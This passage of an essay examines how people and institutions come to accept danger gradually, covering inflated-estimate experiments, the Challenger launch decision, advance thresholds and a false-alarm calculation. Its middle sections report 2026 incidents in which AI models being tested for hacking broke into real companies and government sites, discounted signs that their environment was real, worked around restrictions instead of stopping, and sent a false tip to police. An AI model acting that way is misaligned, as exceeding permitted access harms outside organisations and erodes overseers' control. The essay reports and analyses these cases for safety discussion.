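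For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, from $10 to $14. For the others, they stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the first group approved 52 per cent of them and the second 24 per cent. Greed can't easily explain this difference, because participants in both groups earned 56 cents for approving a $14 estimate and lost an average of 50 cents in penalties. In a second experiment, participants who had seen the estimates rise gradually then valued the jars at $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump, which suggests that the gradual rise had shifted their sense of what a $10 jar looked like.

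These results are no longer safe to rely on. Max Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on the site Many Co-Authors that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. After researchers accused Francesca Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies, her co-authors set up the site to record where their data came from. According to the site's entry for this paper, she was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

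*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found the opposite pattern in people's own behaviour. Across four experiments, participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so straight away than after committing minor ones. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because bribing someone is different from approving somebody else's exaggeration. But the claim that people accept almost anything in small enough steps has little experimental support.

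### Normalisation of deviance

The best-known case of experts accepting a danger in stages is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber rings that sealed it failed in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the company that made the boosters judged this joint in the years before the launch.

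The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and concluded the risk was acceptable. When later flights came back with damaged rings, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something its own standards originally ruled out. She found that people had mostly followed the rules at each step.

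The engineers noticed the damage when they inspected the joints after flights, and some warned of a catastrophe. Normalisation therefore differs from Gino and Bazerman's explanation, in which people fail to notice a change, and from the way people lose track of slowly warming winters. Better instruments would not have stopped it, because the engineers had accurate measurements but had changed the standard they used to judge them.

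On the night before the launch, the booster company's engineers advised against flying below 12 °C, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. A NASA manager objected to their inventing a new launch rule so late, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle took off at about 2 °C. The engineers struggled to prove their case partly because they looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without ring damage, and the full record showed that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 17 °C or below, but on only three of the 20 at 19 °C or above.

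That comparison is easier to think of for someone who knows what destroyed the shuttle. But the engineers were already worried about the cold on the night before the launch, so they had reason to make it. Wohlstetter's account of ambiguous signals fits the earlier years of the programme better than it fits that night.

### The disclosures of 2026

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* separates fire alarms, which are milestones in AI ability, from warning shots, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Several companies reported something close to a warning shot in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them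 to the internet.

Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its own models, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express later reported break-ins by Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

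On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026).

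The companies responded first. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations with its October report, ten weeks after its first disclosure. News organisations covered the incidents as they emerged. Governments moved more slowly and in different directions. On 14 September, five days after the last of Anthropic's four disclosures, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026).

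The European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers on 2 August. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, in which case Europe's rules would not apply to the stage at which these incidents occurred.

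### Whether people reacted less each time

If people had become used to these incidents, later disclosures should have drawn weaker reactions than earlier ones. Instead, the official response grew stronger, from questions in October to planned investigations in December. But investigations take months to prepare, so the Commission may still have been reacting to July's news. It may also have been reacting to all the incidents together, in which case each new one could have caused less alarm than the last while the pressure to act kept growing.

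Press coverage is also an unreliable measure, because the incidents were too different to compare directly. A false tip that ended up as spam deserves less attention than a break-in at a company. Editors also value novelty, and the Indian Express presented its story as the first known breakout by Google's AI. Even a clear fall in coverage would not prove that people cared less. Twitter users, for example, stopped mentioning unusual weather while it still affected their mood.

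The evidence therefore can't settle the question. A researcher could learn more by counting articles and official statements after each disclosure and asking people who didn't know the dates to rate how serious each incident was. The order of disclosure would still not reliably show the order of events. The model sent its false tip in July, before most of the break-ins became public, so October's news did not show that the precautions taken after the summer had failed.

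Vaughan's account suggests asking, more precisely, whether a company changes its standard to fit what its models do. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access was the opposite of normalisation, much as grounding the shuttle in 1985 would have been. A company that kept testing and reported each incident as within the range of earlier ones would repeat NASA's mistake. Outsiders would need to see the standard as well as the incidents to detect this.

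### Thresholds fixed in advance

Setting a threshold in advance is meant to prevent such drift. People who decide beforehand which result will make them stop have a fixed baseline, and a yes-or-no event is easier to notice than a trend, as in the freezing-lake experiment. The NASA manager's complaint about a rule made on the eve of a launch would not have applied if engineers had set the minimum temperature years earlier. Grace adds a social reason for thresholds. Someone who says today that they will leave if the alarm rings has a reason to go when it does, and reveals less fear by going.

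Thresholds can fail because they measure the wrong thing, as chess did. They can also be hard to apply, because tests may show that a system is near a dangerous level but not whether it has passed it. And the people who set a threshold can usually change it, often just when it would start to work against their interests.

Anthropic's experience illustrates the last two problems. Its 2023 policy defined dangerous levels of ability in advance and committed the company to pause training if it could not have matching safeguards ready. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, because a model could come close to one without anyone being able to tell whether it had crossed it. In place of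 the commitments, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

Chris Painter of the evaluator METR found the change understandable but worrying. He told TIME, for its article *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (February 2026), that without yes-or-no thresholds danger might rise slowly and no single moment would set off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a harsher statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Over 1,000 people had signed within a week.

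On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, on its own, delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, which gives some support to Anthropic's argument in February that one company achieves little by pausing alone. But a voluntary delay doesn't replace a commitment, because nobody outside the company can know in advance what would trigger the next delay.

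Anthropic's critics are right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has crossed its own threshold, though some thresholds did turn out to be unclear, as Anthropic says. Both problems would be smaller if an outside body set the thresholds for every developer and decided in advance how to handle an unclear result. For example, it could require a developer to stop unless tests showed that its model was below the threshold. Such a rule would cause more false alarms, which have their own drawbacks.

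### How many alarms are false

Suppose that two of every 1,000 AI incidents truly foreshadow a disaster. A test catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two dangerous incidents and 49.9 of the 998 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

1.8 / (1.8 + 49.9) = 3.5 per cent

The test is accurate, but there are 499 harmless incidents for every dangerous one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The attempts to pick out historic diplomatic cables had the same problem because such cables are rare. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

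| Assumption changed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| The test catches every dangerous incident | 3.9% |
| The test wrongly flags only 1% of harmless incidents | 15% |
| 20 in 1,000 incidents are dangerous | 27% |
| A second, independent test of the same quality also flags the incident | 39% |

A single alarm raises the probability of disaster about 17-fold, from 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. Disaster remains unlikely, but the alarm should not be ignored. A response certain to prevent the disaster is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.5 per cent of the harm. Cutting a model off from the internet, repeating a test or warning other companies easily meets that standard. Halting an entire industry for years on one alarm would not if the likely disaster were a costly hack, but a 3.5 per cent chance of human extinction would justify very expensive measures.

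If there is time, the best next step is a second test. Requiring both tests to flag an incident raises the share of alarms that are real to 39 per cent, but lowers the share of dangerous incidents caught from 90 to 81 per cent. The tests also need to fail for different reasons. Two teams that use the same faulty test environment would probably make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

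People may dismiss a test as useless and stop listening long before a true alarm arrives. Even if the test works as described, there is a 49 per cent chance that the first 20 alarms will all be false. Such a run would be only weak evidence that the test is useless, because a useless test would produce it only about twice as often, 96 per cent of the time. If the test works, the twenty-first alarm still has a 3.5 per cent chance of being true. The officers who relaxed after earlier false alarms about Japan may have given those alarms too much weight.

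The figure of two in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one for AI. Estimating it would require a record of every incident, including those that came to nothing, and of how serious each looked at the time. Companies now disclose mainly the incidents they consider worth reporting, so outsiders are in much the same position as the engineers who looked only at the flights with damaged rings.
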